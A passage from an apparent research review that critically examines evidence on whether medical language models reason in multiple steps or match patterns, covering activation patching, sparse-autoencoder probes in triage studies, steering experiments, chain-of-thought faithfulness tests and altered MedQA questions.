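- They removed one layer at a time and asked GPT-4o to rate how much the response deteriorated.
- They used activation patching between pairs of similar prompts, one layer at a time.

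Clustering shows only that information is decodable. Removing a layer is an intervention, but a crude one, because a layer does many things besides medicine. Patching can test a more specific difference. In one example, a patient has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the expected diagnosis is angina. In the other, shortness of breath becomes coughing and the expected diagnosis is pneumonia. If d is the score of "Angina" minus the score of "Pneumonia", the effect of patching is

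P = (d(patched) − d(coughing)) / (d(breathless) − d(coughing))

Suppose the score is 2 for the breathless patient and −2 for the coughing patient. A patch that raises the second score to 1 has an effect of (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75, so the patched layer carries most of the information that decides between the two answers. That information might be a representation of angina or only the words "shortness of breath", so patching a whole layer does not distinguish a direct association from a chain.

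For Llama 3.3 70B, the combined map places age in layers 0–5, symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, diseases in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37, and drugs in layers 15–45. The results for drug doses were less conclusive. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that most medical knowledge is in the first half of the model's 80 layers. Most of their analyses of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B pointed to the second half instead, so the finding does not hold for language models in general.

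The map also depends on how they chose which layers to mark. For clustering, they marked the layers where the score rose fastest, not where it was highest. Disease clusters in Llama were clearest at layer 58 and symptom clusters at layer 63, both in the second half of the model. For the other three techniques, they marked layers with values in the top quarter, which always includes some layers even if the differences between layers are tiny.

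The four techniques also used different prompts. The clustering test for diseases used sentences that name the disease, such as "A patient was diagnosed with COPD", while the patching test asked the model to infer a disease from symptoms. If both tests identify the same layers, those layers may perform diagnosis in the patching test but a different task in the clustering test.

Marinescu and colleagues also found that Llama grouped drugs more by medical specialty than by mechanism of action. Atorvastatin and amlodipine, for example, are both heart and circulation drugs, but atorvastatin lowers cholesterol and amlodipine relaxes blood vessels. The best clustering score was 0.19 ± 0.13 for specialty and 0.07 ± 0.08 for mechanism, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean clearer clusters.

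We would expect drugs to group by specialty if the model had learned which drugs appear in similar texts. But the clusters are weak and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Prompts such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" also give the model no reason to use the drug's mechanism. Asking why two drugs are dangerous together would be a better test, because the model might need their mechanisms to answer.

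The age results also show that a decodable category isn't necessarily medical. At layer 37, Llama's representations of patients showed a gap between the ages of 17 and 18, a boundary that matters more in law than in biology.

### When the strongest features encode words

*Understanding clinical reasoning variability in medical large language models* (Modi, Krull, Johnson and co-authors, 2026) tested GPT-5, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM-Llama3-70B on cancer staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread. The test used 355 systematic alterations of cancer cases that physicians had checked. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted staging accuracy by over 50%. The models also gave definite stages for patients whose descriptions contained too little information.

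A model that worked out the stage from the tumour's size and spread should give the same stage however the prompt is laid out, so the instability is a reason to doubt that the models reliably do this. But it doesn't show that they used direct associations, since a change of format can also prevent a model from reporting a conclusion it has reached. II-Medical-8B gave nearly every patient the same letter even though it separated their diseases internally, and the triage studies raise a similar problem.

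Modi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the open models' activations, using 1 billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes. In MedGemma, the most strongly active features encoded which word was present, while weaker features encoded its meaning in context. In OpenBioLLM, the two kinds of information were spread more evenly across features.

The difference matters because researchers often look at the strongest features first. For example, "liver metastases" and "no liver metastases" point to very different stages, but MedGemma's strongest features might be almost identical for both, and the word "no" might show up only in weaker ones. A researcher who ignored the weaker features could conclude that the model merely matches words. But weak features can still have a large effect on the answer if later layers give them a lot of weight, and strong features can have no effect. Researchers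 would have to suppress the word features and the context features separately and compare the answers to find out which kind determines the stage the model gives.

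## Triage studies: when a model encodes the right urgency and answers wrongly

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, often before anyone knows what is wrong. It is useful for studying wrong answers because, once a model has assessed the urgency, it only has to choose one of a few fixed recommendations. If researchers can read the right urgency from a model's activity but the model recommends the wrong level of care, the error may lie in choosing the recommendation rather than in assessing the patient.

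Triage can involve multi-hop reasoning or pattern matching. A model could infer diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) from a patient's findings and then classify the case as an emergency, or it could link the findings to "emergency" directly. The studies below examine how a model turns the urgency it encodes into an answer, not whether it made a diagnosis first.

Many of their cases come from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that adds findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians assigned the resulting 60 vignettes to four levels of care:

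- A: care at home is enough
- B: a medical appointment in the coming weeks
- C: a medical appointment in the next 24–48 hours
- D: immediate care in an emergency department

Two neighbouring triage levels are acceptable for half of the vignettes. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended level C in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, an under-triage rate of 51.6%. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, two about ketoacidosis and two about asthma. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma explanation, the model described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation but argued that the findings did not prove respiratory failure.

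### The same patients, answered by letter or in free text

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 60 vignettes, reworded as messages from patients. In one condition, the model answered freely, and two larger LLMs converted its advice into a triage level. In the other, the prompt added only 50–60 tokens of instructions and options after the same message, and the model had to reply with a letter from A to D.

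| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy in free text | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | +16.7 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | −10.0 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 | 0.45 |

Answering in free text raised accuracy for the smallest model and lowered it for the 12B model, while the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. All the accuracies are less impressive than they look, because level C is acceptable for 38 of the 60 patients. A model that always answered C would score 63%, which is higher than Gemma 3 4B scored when answering by letter.

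In 14 cases, the 4B model was right only in free text, and in 13 of those it chose B by letter but recommended C in free text. The researchers then kept the four options but tried all 23 other ways of assigning letters to them. Accuracy rose to 69.8% on average, close to the free-text result. Relabelling the options doesn't change the patient's condition or the information the model receives, so many of the original errors must have depended on the answer format.

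The format doesn't explain every error, though. The 4B model chose the emergency department on 2 of the 1,380 relabelled prompts, and it also got all four clear emergencies wrong in free text.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger commercial models are also sensitive to format. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. When they had to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency option only 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25, respectively. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

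On the original 60 vignettes, the effect was reversed, with six commercial models scoring 78.7% in free text and 84.4% when they answered the same messages with a letter. They under-triaged the four clear emergencies 50% of the time in free text and 21% of the time by letter. But the judges had scored every free-text "miss" as level C. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised a glucose and ketone check, same-day care, and the emergency department if the results were high or the patient could not check. A physician who reviewed two of the responses to these emergency vignettes considered them appropriate and safe. Some apparent failures to act on the right assessment may therefore be reasonable conditional advice that doesn't fit a four-point scale.

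Newer models still under-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory questions and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%.

### Where probes find the urgency

Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked for representations of urgency in the three open-weight models by training probes on SAE features from one late layer of each. They trained the probes to distinguish the 28 vignettes for which the emergency department was an acceptable answer from the other 32.

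| Model | AUC on the patient's message (letter / free text) | AUC at the last token of the prompt (letter / free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The probes did almost equally well on the patient's message in both formats. As the researchers acknowledge, this was bound to happen, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens and the answer instructions come after the message. The result does rule out the idea that the letter format makes the model misread the patient's message from the start.

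Urgency was harder to decode at the last token, where the model begins its answer. The AUC fell by similar amounts in both formats, so this drop alone can't explain why the formats produced different answers.

The near-perfect AUCs don't show that a model represented the need for immediate care in the few cases that strictly require it. Of the 28 "emergency" vignettes, 24 also accept level C, a visit within 24–48 hours. In those 24, the probe is scored as correct if it reports an emergency, but the model is scored as correct even if it recommends the later visit.

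Every scenario appears in two versions with the same correct urgency level. The researchers trained each probe on all the vignettes except one and tested it on that one, which would have left the other version of the same scenario in the training data. The probe could have matched the test vignette to its other version and repeated the label. Holding out both versions together would show how much this affected the results.

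Qwen's result at the last token shows that a failed probe can also mislead. The probe was at chance there, but when answering by letter, the model was correct for 12 of the 18 patients who needed only A or B, and for 21 of the 28 for whom the emergency department was acceptable. The answers reflected urgency to some extent, so information about urgency must have reached them in a way the probe missed. It may have been in the roughly one third of Qwen's activity at that layer that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or later layers may have retrieved it from the patient's message through attention.

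### Which features push the chosen letter

The researchers also estimated how much each feature at the last token contributed to the score of each letter. For a feature f and a letter ℓ,

contribution(f, ℓ) = a(f) × (d(f) · u(ℓ))

where a(f) is the feature's activation, d(f) is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and u(ℓ) is the direction that raises the letter's score. If a feature is active at 2 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the letter's score.

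For each model, the researchers had selected three features that respond to medical text but rarely to other text. These features were active while the model processed the patient's message but inactive at the last token in all 60 cases, so they contributed nothing to the answer letter. The researchers then grouped the remaining active features in the Gemma models by where each was most active. Features that peaked in the answer instructions and options accounted for 93.2% of the unsigned contributions in the 4B model and 91.9% in the 12B model.

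"Unsigned" means that contributions for and against a letter both count as positive amounts, which can make a group of features look more decisive than it is. Suppose that some format features add 5 points to the lead of C over B, others subtract 4, and features from the patient's message add 1. The format features account for 9 of the 10 unsigned points, or 90%. But C's final lead is 2 points, and half of it comes from the patient's message.

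Similarly, in the 12B model, features that peaked in the patient's message supplied 8.1% of the unsigned contributions but 22.6% of the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up. In the 4B model, such features worked slightly against the chosen letter on average, though the confidence interval included zero.

The three medical features are also a poor measure of whether clinical information reaches the answer. Each Gemma SAE has 16,384 features, and the selected ones detect medical content in general, not urgency. In the 4B model, they were most active on words such as "blood" and "neck" and were inactive for several of the patients. We have little reason to expect such features to be active at the end of an instruction about letters.

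The larger group of "format" features might contain clinical information, because the researchers classified them by where in the text they peak and don't yet know what they encode. A feature that marks the emergency room option as right for the patient would peak on that option's text and count as a format feature, even though it depends on the patient's symptoms. This is a realistic possibility, because Ameisen and colleagues found features that mark the correct option in their multiple-choice example.

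The formula also counts only direct linear effects. It leaves out what later layers do with a feature, which matters most in the 12B model, where about a third of the network comes after the analysed layer. It also leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which is about 14% of the activity in the 4B model.

The researchers found medical content at the last token when they used a different method. They ran a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activity in sentences, on the 12B model. In all 60 cases, its description of the last token was mainly about the multiple-choice format but also mentioned medicine. The clinical information was still there but had become less prominent.

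To test for a causal effect, the researchers removed from the 4B model the three features most closely aligned with the difference between the formats. In a separate experiment, they pushed the model's activity away from the letter format. The interventions changed no more than 2 of the 60 answers. Removing the features was a weak test, because it eliminated only about 0.4% of the activity at a typical token. For now, the relabelling experiment is better evidence that the answer format caused errors than any measurement inside the models.

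### Trying to correct the answer from inside

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make models act on information that a probe could find. They used 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

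By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activity separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

The subtraction mixes two different measures. AUC measures how well the probe ranks patients, while the detection rate also depends on how readily the model recommends urgent care. Comparing accuracies is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the 400 messages correctly, and the model answered 281 of them correctly (70%), a gap of 26 points.

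The program also missed some good answers. For example, its list included "contact your provider" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised the detection rate to 73%, cut missed hazards from 79 to 39, and reduced the researchers' estimate of the gap to 25 points. Even that list may be too strict, because 21 of the 132 physician-written hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to those need not send anyone to a doctor.

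Basu and colleagues then tested four ways to correct the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named concepts that researchers can adjust. The other three used Qwen.

| Method, at its most favourable reported setting | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
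| Setting SAE features to their usual level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards and made the model miss 29 it had previously detected, so the hazard-related concepts had no special effect. The SAE result is strange because the method replaces part of the model's activity with an imperfect reconstruction, which should disturb at least a few answers, yet even intervening on random features changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the intervention may also have failed to work as intended.

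The paper concludes that only the separator vector gave a net benefit, although its figures also show one for activation patching. The two methods are almost the same, since both add the average difference in activity between detected and missed hazards at the last token, one layer apart. Neither had a net benefit at strength 1, and the better result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

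Even the gain of 15 cases may be too optimistic. The researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and they ran no random control at strength 10. They also don't report what steering did to the 256 benign messages. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct many missed hazards but also send healthy people to hospital. Because about half of the original misses disappeared with a better list of phrases, some apparent corrections may have changed only the wording.

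A probe can be right even when a correction based on it fails, because the direction that reveals information can differ from the direction that controls the answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. A probe separated the two kinds with an AUC of 1, but steering with the average difference between them led the model to make up more answers. A separate direction that promotes refusals was nearly perpendicular to one that detected the invented things.

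Basu and colleagues' separator vector likewise overlapped only partly with the direction that distinguishes hazardous from benign messages (cosine similarity 0.50), and they did not steer along that direction. Apart from the doubtful SAE test, their experiments therefore don't show whether Qwen's answers use the information the probe found.

### The probe may be picking up alarming words

A successful probe might be responding to superficial cues that tend to accompany urgent cases, and not to the model's assessment of urgency.

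In the study by Basu and colleagues, one such cue is the source of the message. Hazards make up 66% of the physician-written messages but only 6% of the real ones. A classifier that flagged every physician-written message, without using any medical information, would correctly classify 132 hazards and 188 benign messages. Its accuracy would be 80% and its AUC about 0.83. Qwen's accuracy was 70%.

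However, the source can't be the whole explanation. The hazardous and benign messages form 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and an AUC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked the benign message higher in about 1.8% of them, or roughly 680. The physician-written messages form 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if every mistake fell among those, the probe would have ranked about 92% of them correctly. It must have picked up something that separates hazardous messages from benign ones even when physicians wrote both.

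The probe could be detecting vocabulary. Basu and colleagues averaged the model's activity over all the tokens in a message, and their probe reached an AUC of 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. An average at that depth is close to a weighted word count. The probe did best at layer 23, but its AUC there was less than 0.02 higher, so most of its success did not depend on later processing.

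Neither triage study compares its probe with a classifier that sees only the text, which would show how much of the probe's success comes from words. Such comparisons in other fields give mixed results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe clearly outperformed a classifier based on word statistics. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79% of them correctly on the property being tested, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers.

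The safety probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also beat a text classifier, but at their default threshold they flagged roughly a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A probe can thus pick up more than individual words and still respond to how alarming a text seems.

Suppose a model is triaging two messages. One person writes, "I read that a stiff neck can mean meningitis, but mine is just sore from painting the ceiling." Another writes, "I've used my inhaler four times today and it isn't doing much, but I don't want to bother anyone." The second person's problem is more urgent, even though the first message contains a more alarming word. A probe that detects the model's assessment of urgency should therefore rank the second message higher, while one that detects only vocabulary might not.

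The two readings explain the same wrong answer differently. If the probe detects an assessment of urgency, the model inferred that the patient was in danger, but that inference didn't determine its answer. If the probe detects alarming words, the model may never have combined the findings. Neither a wrong answer nor a successful probe therefore establishes whether clinical inference took place, and a successful probe also doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

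Some evidence for a gap between assessment and answer comes from written reasoning rather than probes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested newer models on cancer cases. In 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Although a doctor can see such a mention, it is weaker evidence than a stated conclusion, because the model may have listed the right step among several and then rejected it.

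## Written explanations as evidence of reasoning

A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, and it can state each hop of a diagnosis in words. Doctors can then read the intermediate conclusions, and researchers can edit them without access to the model's internal activity. Outside researchers can therefore study commercial models too.

A written chain counts as multi-hop reasoning only if the answer depends on the written conclusion. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Shen and colleagues point out that this differs from being correct. A model can write a sound medical argument for a diagnosis it reached in some other way, or a mistaken argument that it did follow.

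### Why a matching explanation proves little

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received clinical notes, laboratory results and scans, and had to give a diagnosis and explain it. Pairs of specialists had agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 patients. A jury of three LLMs scored each model's diagnosis and its reasoning separately, from 1 to 5.

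Across 3,033 matched pairs, the rank correlation between diagnosis and reasoning scores was 0.85, and the two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching, although they say their study does not address whether models reason like physicians. The number of pairs is puzzling, since ten models and 300 patients allow at most 3,000, and the paper's table of results lists 2,734 diagnoses.

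More importantly, the conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation. Suppose a model links a cough and weight loss directly to tuberculosis and then writes an explanation. If the patient has tuberculosis, the explanation will include the findings that support it, and both scores will be high. If the patient has lung cancer, the explanation will support the wrong disease, and both scores will be low. The scores would be closely correlated even though the diagnosis didn't depend on any intermediate conclusion.

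The scoring may also have strengthened the correlation. The same jury scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning, and according to the paper's methods it saw neither the patient's record nor the specialists' reasoning. It could therefore judge whether an explanation argued for the right disease much more easily than whether it used the patient's findings properly. On a set of outputs that specialists also scored, the correlation between the jury's reasoning scores and the specialists' was only 0.66. The samples differ, but the jury's reasoning scores seem to have matched its own diagnosis scores more closely than they matched the specialists' reasoning scores.

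Comparing models' explanations with doctors' gives more information about their content, but it has the same limit. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's written reasoning covered 64.2% of the reasoning steps that clinicians gave in published case reports. Further training on such reports made several smaller models cover more of the steps, but this doesn't establish that they used those steps to reach their answers.

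### Comparing explanations across patients

A physician with a well-organised understanding of kidney disease should reason in similar ways about two patients who have it. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for this consistency in 750 explanations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three different prompts.

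GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph. The nodes include symptoms and candidate diagnoses, and the links show how they relate, such as when a symptom supports one diagnosis or counts against another. Patel checked 30 graphs against the original text and judged 98.4% of their links correct.

Graphs of clinically similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. Patel also compared the graphs of pairs of models that had diagnosed the same patient. Their similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

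This is weak evidence that models reason in the same way whether they are right or wrong, because the similarity score barely reflects medical content. The table breaks down the average for similar cases under the prompt that asked for structured reflection.

| What the score compares | Weight | Average similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of links between nodes | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.306 |
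| Diagnoses named | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Symptoms and other findings named | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| General descriptions, such as "acute-onset" | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| Share of links that contrast diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.098 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.456 |

Even the score of 0.51 for general descriptions comes almost entirely from pairs where neither explanation contained one, because these pairs count as perfect matches. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, so a similarity of 0.488 mostly means that two graphs have the same form.

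Patel recognises this and analysed the medical content separately. Similar cases shared slightly more of it than dissimilar ones (0.0021 compared with 0.0006), but both values are close to those from shuffled labels. The measure is also unreliable. When GPT-5.4 converted the same explanation into a graph twice, the content of the two graphs had a similarity of only 0.43.

It is unclear how much overlap to expect from an expert, because the study includes no explanations by physicians and two patients in the same group might share little more than an affected organ. The results are a reason not to assume that a model will explain the next patient as it explained the last one. They are not evidence of pattern matching because, as Patel notes, the graphs describe the reasoning a model expresses, not its internal computation.

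### Removing steps from the written chain

Researchers can test whether the written chain produced the answer by changing the chain, for example by cutting it short and making the model answer from what remains. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after the full chain, it didn't need the later sentences to reach it. *MamaReason* (2026) distinguishes this test from reading which diagnosis the model has already written before the cut.

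Another method removes one reasoning step at a time. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues had commercial models answer 100 MedQA questions with written reasoning. They replaced each step in turn with a "redacted" marker and ran the model again, counting a step as causal if the answer changed. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, only about 10% of steps were causal, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it made them worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions.

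These results are good evidence that most individual sentences are dispensable, but weaker evidence that the chain as a whole is. Suppose a model's chain states in three different sentences that a patient probably has preeclampsia, and any one of them is enough to lead the model to generate a question about vision. Removing one sentence would leave the other two, so the test would count none of the three as causal, even though removing all three might change the answer.

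*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* uses the term "scaffolding" for cases where writing out the reasoning greatly improves accuracy even though the specific steps are interchangeable. It uses "decoration" only for chains that contain no necessary steps and don't improve accuracy.

Even after researchers remove the word "preeclampsia" everywhere, the model can still infer the disease again internally from the patient's description. An unchanged answer would show that the model didn't need the written diagnosis, but it could still have depended on one it inferred internally.

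Replacing a step is more informative than removing it, for the same reason that replacing Texas with California was more informative than suppressing Texas. If researchers changed "preeclampsia" to "gallbladder disease" in the written chain and the model then asked about pain after fatty meals, the later steps would evidently depend on the written diagnosis. But the model might just follow any text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises this problem for medical models that also read images, and argues that tests of their written reasoning need to control for it. Researchers could check for this by putting the same false diagnosis in the user's message, as a colleague's opinion, and comparing the effects.

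### When a wrong hint changes the answer

Researchers can use a model's deference to hints to test whether its explanations are faithful. They ask the same question with and without a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint and not only the patient's symptoms.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, carried out the first part of this test on MedGemma 27B. They added a sentence to each of 1,273 exam questions, telling the model that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong answer was correct. In 135 cases (10.6%), the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

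Their paper describes the problem as models inventing medical rationales to justify wrong hints. However, they instructed MedGemma to output only a letter, so it produced no rationales to examine. The experiment shows that a hint can override a correct answer, but not how the model would have explained the change.

The researchers then tried to undo the effect by changing the model's internal activity. They first suppressed the features whose activity differed most between the hinted and unhinted prompts, but this corrected none of the 135 answers. They conclude that the bias is spread over many features. But the suppressed features may have responded to the added sentence about colleagues and had little influence on the answer.

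Steering worked better. At each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity between hinted and unhinted prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered. They also tried sorting the prompts into two groups and calculating a separate direction for each.

| Method, at layer 29 | Hinted answers corrected | Right answers kept on questions without a hint |
|---|---|---|
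| One direction for all prompts | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| Separate directions for two groups of prompts | 29.2% | 73.0% |

The second method corrected more answers but made over a quarter of the correct ones wrong, which Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz consider too many for clinical use. They also calculated the single direction from all 135 cases, so testing it on the same cases may exaggerate its benefit, and they describe no comparison with random directions. The improvement is some evidence that activity around layer 29 influences whether the model follows the hint, but it reveals little about how the model reached its original, correct diagnoses.

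### Errors in the written reasoning, and an attempt to steer it

Explanations can still show where an argument goes wrong, whether or not the model relied on it. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) read the reasoning behind the wrong answers of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had missed 63 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. They looked up the original questions and found that 14 depended on a missing figure and that the publishers had since corrected ambiguities in another 12, which left 37 errors to explain.

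Two of the researchers sorted o1's 37 wrong answers by the main fault in the reasoning. They found 11 errors in weighing the patient's information, 11 in treatment decisions, nine in diagnostic reasoning, and six in ethics or statistics. They then gave the same 37 questions to three other models, which got between 38% and 49% of them right. This doesn't show that those models are better than o1, because the researchers had selected the questions that o1 failed.

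One question required several steps of reasoning. The patient lacked the antibody IgA. IgA deficiency is associated with coeliac disease, and patients with coeliac disease often lack fat-soluble vitamins. A lack of vitamin E, one of these vitamins, can cause the anaemia and poor coordination named in the correct option. In its written reasoning, o1 considered IgA deficiency and linked the correct option to vitamin E, but it never connected IgA deficiency to vitamin E. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote that it was choosing the only option that mentioned antibodies.

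If that explanation is faithful, o3-mini matched a word in the options to the subject of the question. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that written explanations may not be faithful. They also read only the explanations for wrong answers, so they would have missed cases where a faulty argument led to a right answer.

In a separate experiment, they tried to improve the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. They trained an SAE on one of its layers and looked for features that became active around a list of words typical of reasoning. They then amplified selected features at two strengths.

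| Question set | Accuracy unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Average length of reasoning in tokens (unsteered / 2 / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 1,682 / 1,886 / 2,912 |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 670 / 861 / 2,187 |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 1,287 / 1,500 / 2,457 |

The gains on the first two sets were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues attribute them to specific reasoning pathways rather than longer reasoning, partly because longer explanations were no more accurate within any one condition. That argument is weak, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which could hide a benefit of length. Their stronger evidence is that the reasoning became much longer from strength 2 to strength 4, but accuracy barely changed.

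More importantly, they did not steer random features for comparison, which they leave to future work. They also don't make clear how they chose the features. They write that they steered "top-performing features", and they ranked features by accuracy on the test questions after steering. If they used that ranking to choose the features, some of the gain would be due to luck.

The test statistic for MedQA implies that steering switched about 125 answers between right and wrong. By a rough calculation, if 100 useless features each switched that many answers at random, the best of them would gain about 2.2 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 2.9 points.

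Even if steering reliably improved the model's answers, it would be unclear whether the written reasoning contributed. Steering changes the model's activity while it writes, so it could improve the answer by improving the explanation, or improve each independently. Researchers could test this by giving the unsteered model the explanations written under steering and checking whether its answers also improve.

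### Tracing the computation behind a written step

Circuit-based checks try to compare a model's written reasoning with the computation that produced it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a check that builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A classifier then uses properties of the graph, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected, to predict whether the step is correct.

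The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect steps in arithmetic problems with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, its AUC was 0.70. To catch 95% of the wrong steps there, it would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.57 on the word problems, so a medical version would probably need to be trained on correct and incorrect steps from medical reasoning.

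The graphs can also suggest how to repair a mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the wrong step. But the classifier predicts whether a step is correct, and a correct step can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

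Shen and colleagues address faithfulness more directly. For each sentence of a model's reasoning, they trace a small circuit leading to an informative word and compress it into a list of numbers. They also average the model's activity over the whole sentence to represent what the model wrote. They then connect the sentences in two graphs, one built from the circuits and one from the averages, and treat a large distance between the graphs as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

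They report that this method detects unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets. However, the datasets' labels come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has direct access to the model's true reasoning. The "written" side of the comparison also comes from the model's internal activity, so the method does not compare the circuit with an independent reading of the text.

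Tracing the circuit that leads to the word "preeclampsia" in an explanation can help show why the model wrote that word, but not whether the model then used the word to reach its final answer. To test this, researchers would have to trace the final answer back to the written diagnosis, then change the diagnosis and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

Medicine still lacks such a test. The classifier for written steps has been tried only on logic and mathematics. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that measures how much a model's written reasoning differs from its internal reasoning.

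## Accuracy tests with altered and invented medical questions

Researchers can also look for pattern matching using only a model's answers. They change a question so that its familiar wording no longer leads to the right answer, but keep the medical inference the same. A model that works out the answer from the patient's findings should still get it right, while a model that relies on a learned link between the wording and the answer should do worse.

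These tests work on commercial models and can cover hundreds of questions. But changing a question usually changes more than its wording, so a lower score can have several causes.

### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

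| Model | Right on the original questions | Right on the altered questions | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

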